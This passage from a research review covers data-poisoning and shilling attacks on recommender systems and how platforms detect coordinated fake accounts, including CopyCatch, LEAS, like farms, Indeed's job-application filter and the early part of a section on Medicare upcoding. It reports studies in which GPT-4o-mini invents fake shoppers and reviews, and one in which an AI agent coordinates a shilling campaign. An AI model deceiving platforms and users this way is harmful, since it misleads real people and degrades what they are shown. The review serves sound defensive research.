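Suppose a publisher wants to show a gardening book to people who read thrillers. The attack finds a "trigger" item that is easier to promote to those readers, such as a new thriller. It then creates fake profiles that contain both books, which teaches the recommender to associate the two. Promoting the thriller then also promotes the gardening book. The attacker chooses the trigger by running one round of optimisation for each candidate on the substitute model and picking the one that responds most. Searching all 20,679 items in a set of Amazon book data took about 3.4 hours. Searching only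 the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and gave 95% of the effect.

In the main test on the book data, ten fake profiles (0.1%) put the promoted item in the top 20 for 1.14% of a targeted group, up from zero. An older attack with the same number of profiles left the share at zero. The percentages reported for this test are all multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests that they come from about 1,050 recommendation lists and that the item appeared in 12 of them. With five profiles, it appeared in about four. When the attacker targeted a random third of all users instead of a group with similar tastes, the share reached 0.40% with ten profiles.

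The indirect attack's advantage over the older one is uncertain. The older attack reached no users in Mao and colleagues' test on random users, but it reached 0.31% in another of their tests with apparently the same settings. With five profiles, it reached 0.15% and the indirect attack reached 0.19%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one. Random guessing scores 0.5. "Catch the Black Sheep", a method that starts from a few suspicious actions and spreads suspicion to connected users and items, scored at most 0.22, which means it usually rated fake profiles as less suspicious than real ones. Reversing its ratings would have raised the score to at least 0.78, but an operator who didn't know which accounts were fake would have had no reason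 to reverse them.

A simpler detector, based on how often the items in a profile occur together elsewhere, scored 0.72 when every fake profile contained both the trigger and the target. When only 30% of the profiles contained both, its score fell to 0.61, but the attack also reached fewer people (0.40% instead of 0.74%).

### Profiles written by language models

Gu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to play the fake users. Given a target item, such as a large curved screen, the model generates a person who would want one, with an age, an occupation, interests and reviewing habits. The researchers then prompt it to check whether this person would really like the item, and start again if the answer is no. In the role of this person, the model then picks, rates and reviews other items that the site displays. The attacker needs no access to the site's rating data.

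The text of the fake reviews also helps promote the target product. In one example, a fake user's review of a game controller calls it a "peripheral device" that offers an "immersive" experience. Those words apply equally well to the screen being promoted, so a recommender that learns from review text may connect the two products.

The researchers tested this on three small sets of Amazon data, with fake profiles equal to 5% of the real users, and found that using a language model usually helped, but often only a little. On the largest set, with 3,441 users and 3,569 books, the language-model attack raised the target's predicted rating by 0.74 with one common recommender, compared with 0.65 for a random attack. It put the target in the top ten for 18.9% of users, the same as the segment attack, compared with 10.0% for the random attack. On pet supplies, the segment attack did better (11.6%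 against 9.3%). With a recommender that also used reviews, the language-model attack put the target in the top ten for 1.1% of book users, compared with 0.7% for the best older attack.

Two detectors, one of them trained on labelled examples, had more trouble with these profiles than with the older ones. Most existing detectors use ratings alone, and Gu and colleagues did not test whether software could tell that the reviews were machine-written.

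*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined machine-written reviews with two-level optimisation and reported much larger effects. The tests used Amazon data on 1,429 buyers of musical instruments. With fake profiles equal to 3% of users, LightGCN placed the target item in the top ten recommendations for 25.7% of users, compared with 6.0% under a random attack. With fake profiles equal to 0.5% of users, or about seven profiles, DeepCoNN, a recommender that learns from review text, placed the item in the top ten for 33% of users, up from zero. An attacker with half of the data did almost as well as one with all of it.

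Their evidence that the attack is hard to detect is much weaker. They tested no existing detectors, arguing that those were built for ratings. Instead, they showed that the reviews were fluent and that fake and real profiles overlapped on a plot. But the plot used the internal measurements of a detector that the attack had been trained to evade, so the overlap mainly shows that this training worked.

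### Making the recommender harder to move

Adversarial personalised ranking, or APR, is a defence that uses no fake profiles at all. Its starting point is a loss L that is high when the model ranks items a user has not chosen above items she has. APR trains the model to minimise

L(Θ) + λL(Θ + Δ),

where Θ stands for the model's parameters, including all the user and item vectors. Δ is the change to those parameters, of size at most ε, that makes the loss largest, and λ sets how much this second term counts. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) describes the training as a game in which the model minimises the loss and the change maximises it.

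Suppose the model scores a film the user has watched at 1.1 and one she has not watched at 1.0. If a small change to the parameters can shift the gap by 0.3, the order flips and the second term becomes large. Training therefore widens the gap, for example by moving the scores to 1.5 and 1.0. Fake profiles that shift the gap by 0.3 then no longer change the order.

While the worst-case training for graders searched over answers that a student could submit, APR searches over numbers inside the model, which an attacker can influence only through the data. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess what fake profiles will look like, but the protection covers only small shifts in those numbers. If the operator's data already include fake profiles, training treats their choices as correct and makes the model's fit to them more stable.

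Finding the worst change exactly is too slow, so APR approximates it in one step. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) pointed out that earlier tests had also used only one-step changes, although repeated steps had made attacks in image recognition over 60% more effective.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, tested APR against actual fake profiles. They also proposed a variant called VAT, after noticing that attacks affect few users and are likelier to affect those whose past choices the model fits closely. VAT makes the changes larger for these users and smaller for the rest. (Gu and colleagues found that the least active fifth of users were also easier to influence, probably because the system knows little about their tastes.)

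One test used records of places visited by 29,858 users of Gowalla, a location-sharing service. The researchers added fake profiles, equal in number to 1% of users, to promote five unpopular places. The table shows how often a promoted place appeared in a real user's top 50 recommendations when the recommender used matrix factorisation. "DP" and "Rev" are attacks based on optimisation. The last column shows recommendation quality without an attack, measured as the hit rate for real choices the researchers had held back.

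| Defence | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev | Ordinary hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 0.25% | 11.4% |
| GraphRfi, a detector | 0.16% | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.21% | 10.4% |
| APR | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.03% | 0.26% | 13.1% |
| VAT | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.10% | 13.4% |

APR stopped most of the DP attack but did not help against the other three, whose success rates rose slightly, within the variation between runs. With LightGCN as the recommender, APR reduced the success of all four attacks by 9% to 62%. VAT did better than APR in both cases and remained effective against a version of the DP attack that took the defence into account.

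APR improved recommendation quality, raising the ordinary hit rate from 11.4% to 13.1% on this dataset, with smaller gains on two others. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the changes keep the model from fitting its training data too closely. An operator might want to use APR for this gain even if it gave little protection. Even without APR, some of the attacks barely did better than chance. A random list of 50 of the 40,981 places would include any given place about 0.12% of the time.

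### Training with simulated fake profiles

A developer can generate fake profiles, add them to the training data, and train the recommender to serve real users well despite them. This is a closer equivalent of training a grader on known tricks. *Robust Recommender System* (2023), a survey, warns that this method can make a model more robust without undoing the effect of fake users already in the data. The developer knows that the added profiles are fake, but still treats the attacker's profiles as honest.

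Simulated profiles can also serve as labelled examples for a detector. Zhang and colleagues trained GraphRfi, which combines a recommender with a fraud classifier, on profiles from random attacks and left the other three attacks out of the training data. On the Gowalla data, the success of random attacks was 0.23% with LightGCN and 0.10% with GraphRfi, but the success of bandwagon attacks was higher with GraphRfi, at 0.71% compared with 0.64%.

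Zhang and colleagues conclude that such detectors defend well against attacks that match their training data, but their figures only partly support this. On data from the review site Yelp, again with LightGCN, GraphRfi reduced bandwagon attacks but failed to reduce even the random attacks (0.43% with it, 0.38% without). The defence lowered the ordinary hit rate on Gowalla from 11.4% to 10.4% with matrix factorisation, and barely changed it on the other two datasets.

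### Detectors that use statistics, clustering or a language model

Most detectors look for fake profiles so that the operator can remove them before retraining. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) describes one that looks for unusual combinations of rating statistics (the number, average and spread of each user's ratings) and user attributes such as age. The paper's attack tries to avoid standing out by giving each fake profile the attributes of a real user and generating ratings to match.

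Other detectors compare users with one another. A hundred fake profiles built from the same template may form a dense cluster, which real users rarely do. Clustering can find such a group without labelled examples, but it can also flag real users who happen to have similar tastes.

A third approach uses the content of the items. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first selects users who are unusually similar to another user or who choose an unusual number of unpopular items. A language model then receives the titles and descriptions of everything a selected user chose and assesses whether a real person could plausibly have chosen them. The researchers trained a small model for this step by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts and penalizing missed fake profiles more heavily than false accusations of honest users.

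They tested the method on several sets of data, including MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings. They added 60 fake profiles to its 6,040 real users and averaged the results over six types of attack. Precision in the table is calculated from those numbers.

| Detector | Fake profiles caught | Honest users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect (unusual rating patterns) | 21% | 16.8% | 1% |
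| GAGE (clustering) | 40% | 24.9% | 2% |
| DGA-MFCA (coordinated behaviour) | 59% | 10.1% | 5% |
| CBS (spreading suspicion) | 95% | 1.6% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B, without extra training | 93% | 0.7% | 56% |
| SemanticShield | 100% | 0.07% | 93% |

The older detectors were also inconsistent. On MovieLens, GAGE caught every bandwagon profile but no random ones, while in data on clothing purchases it caught 85% of random profiles. An operator who removed everyone it flagged on MovieLens would discard a quarter of the honest users' data.

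Removing the profiles that SemanticShield flagged did almost no harm to recommendation accuracy. The ordinary hit rate on MovieLens was 34.7% before the attack, 34.3% during it and 34.5% after the removal. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would hardly notice the attack, because promoting five films barely changes how well the system recommends the rest.

SemanticShield had trained on the same six attacks, but with different fake profiles. It also caught at least 97% of profiles from two attacks it had not trained on. Gu and colleagues used a language model to choose items that suited an invented person, so their fake users might pass a check for implausible choices. None of the eight attacks did this, so Li and colleagues' results do not show whether SemanticShield would catch such users.

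### Profiles copied from real people

In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) created natural-looking fake profiles by copying real users' items and ratings and inserting one to three target items. They tested detectors that used LightGCN's user vectors. On a sample of the MovieLens data, the detectors had AUCs of 0.94 to 1.00 against earlier types of attack, but only 0.48 to 0.51 against the copied profiles, which is no better than guessing.

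LightGCN uses only the items a person chose and ignores the ratings. A copied profile contains almost the same items as the original, so it gets almost the same vector. The researchers prove more generally that if the vectors of fake and real profiles have the same distribution, no detector that uses only the vectors can beat guessing. More training would not help, because the vectors do not contain the information the detector needs.

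A detector based on rating statistics also did badly, with its AUC falling from 0.98 to 0.58. A simple check for overlap between profiles worked better. It divides the number of items two profiles share by the number that appear in either, so two profiles of 100 items each with 98 in common score 98/102, or 0.96. Scoring each profile by its highest overlap with any other gave an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97. Average precision, which summarizes how precise the flags are as the operator flags more accounts, was only 0.50 to 0.57, so someone would have to investigate the flagged accounts. An attacker who knew about the check could presumably evade it by mixing parts of several people's histories.

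Copying lowered the AUC of the vector-based detectors from 0.99 to 0.81 on purchases of musical instruments, but only from 0.88 to 0.85 on another set of film ratings. Swarup and colleagues could not explain the difference by the number of items or the number of ratings per user. They measured only detection, so it is unclear how well such copies promote an item.

### Old data and simulated attackers

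Researchers use public data because companies rarely share their own. MovieLens-1M dates from the early 2000s and has about 6,000 users, so few that the smallest attack in Mao and colleagues' tests used a single fake profile. Small catalogues also make promotion look easier. A top-ten list covers more than 1% of the 900 musical instruments in Yang and colleagues' data, but a negligible part of a large shop's range. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with the much lower figures from Gowalla to judge how often attacks succeed.

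Fake profiles can also be easier to detect because of how researchers build them. In one of Swarup and colleagues' tests, the copied profiles always listed the target items last and had artificially regular timestamps. A detector that used the order of choices had an AUC above 0.999. When the researchers put the target items in natural positions, the AUC fell to 0.90. Li and colleagues gave every fake profile in a dataset the same number of items, which could also make the profiles easier to detect.

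Results can also depend on which attacks researchers choose to test. CBS, apparently the same method as the Catch the Black Sheep detector in Mao and colleagues' study, caught 95% of the fake profiles in one study and did worse than guessing in the other. The studies differed in both the share of fake profiles and the type of attack, so neither result shows how the method would perform against an untested attack.

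In most of these tests, the attacker adds fake profiles once, the operator retrains once, and the test ends. On a real platform, people who see the blender may weaken the attack by ignoring the product or returning it with an angry review, or strengthen the attack by buying it. The attacker can also watch what happens and adjust. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) simulate such an attacker, using one AI agent that coordinates others and changes their roles during the campaign. They report that this attack promotes items better than earlier ones and makes representative detectors less effective, and they argue that defences must cope with campaigns that adapt.

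The simulated attackers in these tests get their accounts for free. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would have to pay for accounts, get them past registration limits and bot detection, and keep their activity plausible over time. A platform can also see when its accounts were opened, which devices they share and how their users move around the site. The tables of old ratings used in the tests contain almost none of this information.

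## Detecting coordinated accounts on live platforms

The operator of a live platform can search its records of times, devices and networks for groups of accounts that act together more closely than independent people would.

### From records to groups

The operator first guesses what manipulation would look like, such as many accounts commenting on the same videos within an hour, and uses that guess to decide which traces to collect. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) sorts traces into content (such as images, links and hashtags), activity (times and places) and identity (such as names and profile pictures). Phone numbers, devices and networks are also useful because fraudsters have to share them between accounts to make a profit (Ban, Huang and colleagues, 2018, *FraudTrap*).

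The operator leaves out accounts that have done too little to judge. Two accounts that have each shared only one image will match perfectly if they happen to have shared the same one.

The operator next draws a graph with accounts on one side and their targets, such as videos or products, on the other. A line joins each account to every target it acted on. The operator then uses this graph to build a second one, which links accounts to one another by how similar their actions are. One common measure of similarity is the Jaccard coefficient, the overlap score that Swarup and colleagues used to look for copied profiles. Popular targets should count for less, since two people who both follow a famous singer may have nothing else in common.

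The operator then removes the weak links and looks for groups among the accounts still connected. Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% or 0.5% of links in some of their case studies. A cutoff like this leaves some groups even on a platform where nobody cheats, so people have to inspect the results. On a large platform, they can review only a sample.

Finally, the operator can ignore the group's votes, show the promoted item to fewer people, ask for proof that a person runs each account, or close the accounts.

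### Likes in lockstep

Suppose four accounts like some Facebook pages at these times:

| Account | Page A | Page B | Page C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 10:05 | Wednesday 18:20 | Friday 09:10 |
| 2 | Monday 10:40 | Wednesday 18:05 | Friday 09:45 |
| 3 | Monday 11:10 | Wednesday 19:00 | Friday 10:00 |
| 4 | Monday 10:30 | no like | Saturday 15:00 |

Three likes in a week is ordinary behaviour, so no single row looks suspicious. But accounts 1, 2 and 3 liked every page within about an hour of one another. If two people each like a page at a random moment in a 90-day period, the chance that their likes fall within two hours of each other is about 1 in 540. The chance that this happens on all three pages is about 1 in 157 million.

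Real people tend to be awake at the same hours, which makes coincidental matches between accounts more common. A platform with a million accounts also has about 500 billion pairs of accounts, so even very unlikely matches will sometimes occur. A detector can allow for this by requiring matches across larger groups of accounts or more pages.

Facebook used CopyCatch to look for this pattern. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines lockstep behaviour with three numbers: n users, m pages and a time window of length 2Δt. A group is suspicious if at least n users all liked the same m or more pages, and all their likes for each page fall within one window. The window can be at a different time for each page. With a two-hour window, accounts 1 to 3 meet the definition for n = 3 and m = 3. A looser version requires each user to match only a share of the pages, so a fraudster cannot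 escape detection just by having every account skip a page.

Finding the largest such group is NP-hard, so CopyCatch improves a group step by step. It first keeps the pages fixed and shifts each page's window to capture more users and likes. Then it keeps the windows fixed and replaces pages with others that cover at least the same users. No step can make the result worse, so the search eventually settles, but the group it finds may not be the largest. Facebook ran a faster, approximate version on a network of more than a billion users.

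CopyCatch relied on the assumption that fraudsters selling Facebook likes had to use the same accounts for many customers. A user can like a page only once, so selling likes takes many accounts, and Facebook's other defences made accounts hard to get. CopyCatch did not learn from labelled examples because nobody at Facebook knew for certain which likes were honest.

Beutel and colleagues describe the effect as a rate limit on groups. Suppose CopyCatch flags any 20 accounts that like the same five pages, if their likes for each page fall within one day. A fraudster with 100 accounts can use them all at once for his first four customers. For the fifth, he can use only 19 accounts in any one day, so delivering 100 likes takes more than five days. A limit on individual accounts would not slow him down, because each account has liked only five pages.

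Facebook later built SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. They had observed that malicious accounts act in loose synchrony in many parts of a social network, not just when liking pages. SynchroTrap matches actions that fall within the same time window and groups accounts that behave alike over a sustained period. The operator chooses the length of the window and how similar two accounts must be.

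Some detectors look for coordination in how accounts were set up. Xiao, Freeman and Hwa (2015) note that a fake account can have a real-sounding name and a believable profile. They therefore classify whole clusters of accounts, using statistics on names, email addresses and other text that users enter. For example, an email address made of a first name and four digits is not suspicious by itself, but forty of them in the same cluster might indicate that the accounts are fake.

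### Starting from known fakes

Many fake comments on YouTube consisted of a word or two, such as "cool" or "oh", which real viewers also write, so filters that looked for bad links or advertising missed them. *In a World That Counts* (Li, Martinez and colleagues, 2016) describes a system called LEAS that starts with accounts other YouTube defences have already identified as fake. It uses these as seeds to find other accounts that behave like them.

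LEAS used 30 days of comments to build a graph in which a link between two users showed how many videos they had both commented on. In August 2015 the graph had hundreds of thousands of users and tens of millions of links. For each seed, the system worked as follows:

1. Collect the accounts linked to the seed, then the accounts linked to those, and so on up to a fixed number. Skip accounts with more than 500 links, because known spammers rarely had that many.
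2. Score how closely each account is tied to the seed, using short random walks that start at the seed and move from one linked account to another.
3. Rank the accounts by score and try different cut-offs. Keep the group with the smallest share of links leading outside it.

Starting with 955 seeds, LEAS found about 24,000 accounts, or about 25 per seed. The researchers divided them into two tiers. The first tier contained the roughly 8,500 accounts that LEAS had reached from more than one seed, and the second contained the other 15,500, which it had reached from only one.

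The researchers checked 36 random accounts from the first tier by hand and judged them all fake. The account that LEAS had found from the most seeds (64) was less than ten days old and had posted more than 253 times. But most of the 36 were not new. The most common age was between six months and a year and a half, and one account was over six years old. An operator that trusted older accounts would therefore have missed many of them.

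In the second tier, they judged 98 of the 100 accounts they checked to be fake. They were unsure about the other two. One of these mixed natural comments with fake-looking ones and may have belonged to a real person paid to post.

These checks are good evidence that most accounts in the sampled groups were fake, but the samples are small. Even if 8% of the first tier, or about 680 accounts, had been honest, a sample of 36 would have had a one in twenty chance of including none of them.

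The second sample also came only from dense clusters, where more than 70% of possible pairs of accounts were linked. The manual check did not cover looser clusters. Li and colleagues suspect that these are more likely to come from campaigns that offer users rewards, where the line between fake and real is less clear. YouTube still treated the activity of both kinds of cluster as fake.

Neither check measured how many fake accounts LEAS missed. To estimate that, reviewers would have to examine accounts the system had not flagged. The researchers drew 10,000 random users from the graph for a different comparison, removed 43 already known to be abusive, and noted that the rest might include others. LEAS is also likely to miss any fraudster whose accounts have never been caught, because it has no seed near them.

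YouTube used two penalties. The milder one deleted flagged accounts' fake activity from that day, and the harsher one closed accounts that staff were very confident had offended repeatedly. During a week of test runs, YouTube mainly used the milder penalty, and the number of accounts detected each day stayed roughly level. The researchers would have expected that number to fall if YouTube had closed the accounts.

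### Farms that imitate ordinary users

Researchers can find out what detectors miss by buying fake engagement and seeing which accounts deliver it. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (Ikram, Onwuzurike et al., 2017) did this with 13 honeypots, which were empty Facebook pages set up to attract manipulation. Each page was called "Virtual Electricity" and had the description "This is not a real page, so please do not like it."

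In March 2014 the researchers promoted five pages with Facebook ads and paid four "like farms", which sell likes, to promote the other eight. Two of the farm orders delivered no likes. The other orders and the ads together brought likes from 5,616 different accounts.

Three of the farms made little effort to hide. Their likes arrived in bursts, including one of more than 700 within four hours. A typical account from these farms had liked between 1,200 and 1,800 pages, compared with a median of 34 for a random sample of Facebook users.

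The fourth farm, BoostLikes, delivered its likes gradually over 15 days. Its accounts had many friends, were often friends with one another, and had liked a median of only 63 pages. It charged $190 for 1,000 likes from American users, while the others charged $60 to $95. A month later, one of its 621 accounts had disappeared, compared with 9 to 44 accounts from each of the other farms.

By the summer of 2015, 624 of the 5,616 accounts (11%) were closed, counting those that came through Facebook's advertisements. Of the 4,179 accounts from farms, 376 (9%) were inactive. These figures don't show what share of the farm accounts Facebook had detected, since it may have discounted some likes without closing the accounts, and some owners may have left on their own. But most of the accounts that had sold likes to an obviously fake page were still there more than a year later. Facebook blocked every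 account the researchers used to collect their data.

The researchers then tested whether clustering could separate 3,670 farm accounts from 1,408 ordinary ones. For each order, an algorithm divided the accounts into two groups according to which pages they had liked. Accounts with fewer than ten likes were not included. The table shows the results:

| Farm and type of order | Farm accounts caught | Ordinary accounts flagged | Precision |
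|---|---|---|---|
| AuthenticLikes, US | 681 of 685 | 9 of 578 | 98% |
| AuthenticLikes, worldwide | 448 of 449 | 53 of 580 | 89% |
| MammothSocials, US | 201 of 203 | 22 of 571 | 90% |
| SocialFormula, US | 428 of 429 | 67 of 579 | 86% |
| SocialFormula, worldwide | 431 of 433 | 48 of 578 | 90% |
| BoostLikes, US | 523 of 523 | 588 of 606 | 47% |

Clustering worked well for the US order from AuthenticLikes but failed for BoostLikes, where it caught every account only because it put nearly everyone in the same group. Its precision of 47% is about what an operator would get by flagging every account in the test. Both the BoostLikes accounts and many ordinary users had liked popular pages such as "SpongeBob SquarePants".

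Ikram and colleagues conclude that careful farms can evade CopyCatch and SynchroTrap, but they did not run either system because they lacked the detailed timing data that both require. Their algorithm used only the pages each account had liked. BoostLikes spread its likes out over time, so it might well have evaded the real systems, but the experiment did not test this.

### Adding what the accounts write

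In their public posts, farm accounts also wrote fewer words, used a narrower vocabulary and more often shared other people's material. In *Combating Fraud in Online Social Networks* (2015), Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues used these differences to train a classifier with 16 features. Four covered the number of words, comments, likes and shares, and twelve covered the writing itself, such as word length and readability.

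For each order, the researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the accounts and tested it on the rest. Precision was 99% to 100%, and the classifier caught 93% to 97% of farm accounts. It caught 97% of BoostLikes accounts using all 16 features, but only 32% using the four simpler ones.

These results show that posts can reveal accounts that likes alone do not. They don't show whether the classifier would work on a new farm, because each test used accounts from an order it had also trained on. A fairer test would leave one farm out of training and test the classifier on it, just as researchers test automated graders on tricks left out of training.

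The writing features could also penalise honest users who write simply or in a second language. The classifier measured only English posts and recorded zeros for anyone who had none. If a farm's accounts came mostly from countries where people post in other languages, the classifier might partly have learned to detect which language people used.

Ikram and colleagues argued that farms would find it expensive to imitate the variety of real people's writing. That was reasonable in 2015, but language models have since made fluent, varied text cheap. For example, Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini invent shoppers and write their reviews. Signals that cost money to fake, such as devices and years of believable activity, probably matter more now.

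### Products that share reviewers

A fraudster with enough accounts can use a different subset of them for each customer, so that few accounts act together more than once. Ban and colleagues cite a campaign on the Chinese network Weibo that used three million fake accounts to follow just 20 people, with a different subset following each one.

The FraudTrap system links the targets instead of the accounts. Suppose a fraudster has 5,000 accounts and sells 500 reviews to each of 20 products, choosing accounts at random each time. The average account reviews two products, and most pairs of accounts have none in common. But any two products share about 50 reviewers. If the reviewers had come at random from a million honest customers, two products would usually share none.

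Fraudsters also try to hide by having their accounts review ordinary products, a tactic known as camouflage. This makes each account look more normal, but the products they are paid to review still have reviewers in common. Ban and colleagues showed this by adding a simulated group of 100 fake users and 50 targets to real data. Only 6.6% of the possible links between the users and the targets existed, but the 25 targets they plotted were all linked to one another, with or without camouflage.

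The system can also consider when and where people posted their reviews. Two products that share 50 reviewers are more suspicious if those people reviewed both in the same hour or from the same network. But some overlap is innocent. People who buy a printer often buy its ink, so an operator should compare products with others of the same kind.

FraudTrap is less suited to detecting a small share of fake reviews on popular products. If a product has 50,000 real reviewers, 500 fake ones barely affect its similarity to other products. To save computing time, the system also removes the most popular targets before it starts, assuming that they are usually legitimate.

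### When fake accounts are rare

A detector can do well in a test and still flag mostly honest people on a live platform, because the test usually contains a much larger share of fake accounts. Let p be the share of accounts that are fake, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. Then

precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f].

In the earlier example of a million accounts, 1% of them fake, a detector that caught 90% of the fakes at a 1% false positive rate had a precision of about 48%. Cutting that rate to 0.1% leaves 990 honest accounts among those flagged, instead of 9,900, and raises precision to about 90%. If fake accounts are rarer, precision is lower:

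| Share of accounts that are fake | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% |

The same calculation applies to the like-farm results. In the best case, clustering had a precision of 98%, but more than half of the accounts in that test were fake. It flagged 9 of 578 ordinary accounts, a false positive rate of 1.6%. At that rate, precision would be only about 39% on a platform where 1% of accounts came from that farm.

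The classifier that used posts wrongly flagged one of 282 ordinary accounts when tested on BoostLikes. At the same 1% share, that would give a precision of about 73%. But one error is too few to estimate the false-positive rate reliably, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%, which would reduce precision to about a third.

An operator can improve precision by keeping only the accounts that a second detector also flags. If that detector has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, both will flag 8,100 fake accounts and only 99 honest ones, for a precision of about 99%. In practice, the same unusual but honest behaviour may mislead both detectors, which would make the gain smaller.

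### Automated job applications

CopyCatch, SynchroTrap and LEAS are all more than ten years old, and LEAS was built partly around the defunct social network Google+. A more recent system comes from the job site Indeed, where automated programs submit large numbers of applications. Gangula, Alluri and colleagues, who work at Indeed, presented it at a workshop in February 2026 in *Defending Job Platforms from Non-Genuine Applications Using Layered Detection and Anomaly Modeling*. All their results are self-reported.

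The system looks at one application session at a time and uses six signals:

- whether the clicks appear to come from a real browser
- whether anything has touched a hidden button that a person would not see
- a risk score from Google's reCAPTCHA service
- the number of applications in the past minute
- the number in the past hour
- the time taken to reach the preview page.

An isolation forest combines these signals without needing labelled examples. It repeatedly splits the sessions by choosing a signal and a cut-off at random. A session with forty applications in a minute takes far fewer splits to separate from the rest than an ordinary one does, so the method ranks sessions that need fewer splits as more unusual.

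The system flags about 4% of applications. It only records most of these, but gives applicants a visible reCAPTCHA test for the riskiest ones, which are fewer than 1% of the total. Six weeks after launch, Indeed reported a 10.23% fall in the volume of suspected abuse. That could mean fewer programs were submitting applications, or that some had started to evade detection. Recruiters' complaints about junk applications also fell by 27% from the previous year. This is somewhat better evidence because it doesn't come from the detector, although other things may also have changed.

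Gangula and colleagues report a "false-positive rate" below 5%, but they use the term differently, estimating it mainly from the share of flagged sessions that later led to a positive hiring outcome. Most honest applications fail, so this can greatly understate the number of honest people flagged. In a test before launch, the figure was 3%. If one honest application in twenty normally succeeds, and fake ones never do, that would mean about 60% of the flagged sessions were honest. Indeed does not give the normal success rate, so the real share is unknown.

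The test also flagged exactly 2% of sessions, which matches the share the model was set to treat as unusual, so the figure does not estimate how common abuse is. Indeed's criteria can count an application as non-genuine even when the person who used a program to submit it really wants the job.

Gangula and colleagues' system scores sessions separately, so it could miss a campaign that spreads its applications thinly over many accounts. They plan to add links between accounts, devices and network addresses to detect coordinated campaigns.

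### Honest groups and appeals

Accounts can coordinate, or appear to, without manipulating the platform. Fans may all play a new song in the hour after its release, and campaign members may agree to post the same slogan at noon. A news site's share button can produce thousands of identical messages from people who have never met, and students in the same hall of residence may share a network address.

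Pacheco and colleagues found such ambiguous cases on Twitter. The largest group they found on one day in October 2018 had 404 accounts that posted the same sequences of hashtags. The posts came from Backfire Trump, an app that sent President Trump a tweet whenever someone died from gun violence. The posting was certainly coordinated, but whether it was manipulation depends partly on whether real people had chosen to let the app post for them. In tweets about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, the researchers found 315 accounts in groups that shared the same images. One group supported the protests and two opposed them.

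Checking for automation is not enough either. In two of the three case studies where the researchers could measure automation, most of the coordinated accounts looked more like people than bots. The researchers say their method detects coordination, but not the intent behind it.

A detector that judges accounts as a group can also wrongly flag many people at once, such as every member of a fan club, whereas one that judges accounts separately may make scattered mistakes. The average false positive rate can look low even when one community bears most of the errors.

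An operator can limit the harm to wrongly flagged users by matching the penalty to the strength of the evidence. Under YouTube's milder penalty, such a user lost a day's comments, and Indeed's test delays an honest applicant only briefly. Applicants who pass are exempt from further tests for 24 hours, and people who use screen readers confirm their application by email instead. Closing an account does much more damage, so it needs stronger evidence and a way to appeal.

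Appeals are most useful when a person who did not make the original decision can consider evidence the detector did not have. A fan club can point to the release date of a song, and a student can explain why thirty people share a network address. An appeal decided only by the same model will probably get the same answer. An operator that silently ignores users' votes avoids alerting fraudsters, but honest users cannot appeal a penalty they don't know about.

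Successful appeals also provide labelled examples of honest behaviour that looks suspicious, which an operator can use to correct the detector. They do not measure the false positive rate, because many honest people will give up without appealing and some fraudsters will appeal. The operator could get a better estimate by having people review a random sample of all flagged accounts.

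## Detecting manipulation in the logs of leaderboards, insurers and AI services

Real people and companies can game a system through their own accounts. A health insurer may exaggerate its customers' illnesses, and a person with only one account may vote dishonestly on a leaderboard. Investigators can't tell from a single diagnosis or vote whether it is honest, so they have to compare the whole record with what honest behaviour would have produced.

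### Insurers that exaggerate illness

Medicare, the American public health insurance system for people aged 65 and over, pays private insurers to cover some of its members. The payment follows a published formula that depends on the diagnoses the insurer reports. Reporting extra diagnoses to collect more money, known as upcoding, is illegal. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, cite an estimate that upcoding costs American taxpayers more than $12 billion a year. They put government spending on audits in 2023 at $100.7 million, less than 1% of that cost.

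The government has so little money for audits that it has to choose its targets well. Chang and colleagues try to rank insurers by how willing they are to game the formula. Reported illness alone is a poor guide, because the insurers that report the most may simply have sicker members.

In their model, an insurer chooses what share of its members, d, to report as having a disease. It picks the d that maximises

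R(d) − λc(d − d*),

where d* is the share who really have the disease, R is the payment, and c is the cost of exaggerating. The number λ measures how strongly that cost deters this particular insurer, so a low λ means that it is more willing to game. The government sees d but not d* or λ.

In one of their examples, R(d) is d and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, so the best choice is d* + 1/(2λ). Insurer A has a λ of 10, and 5% of its members are ill, so it reports 10%. Insurer B has a λ of 30, and 12% of its members are ill, so it reports about 13.7%. B reports more illness, although A exaggerates three times as much. The reported rates give only a lower limit for each λ, and here the limit is higher for A (5) than for B (3.66), although B has the higher λ.

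The order comes out right if the government asks what B would have reported about A's members. The answer is about 6.7%, compared with A's 10%, and the patients are the same, so the difference must come from λ. This is a causal comparison in which the insurer plays the part that a drug plays in a medical trial. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict whether a patient will receive the diagnosis, given the patient's characteristics and insurer.
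2. For each pair of insurers, predict the diagnosis rate that each would report for the same patients.
3. Rank the insurers by these comparisons, with those that would report more illness at the top.

Chang and colleagues prove that this gives the correct order of λ if the predictions are accurate enough and several assumptions hold:

- All insurers face the same payment formula and the same cost function, and differ only in λ.
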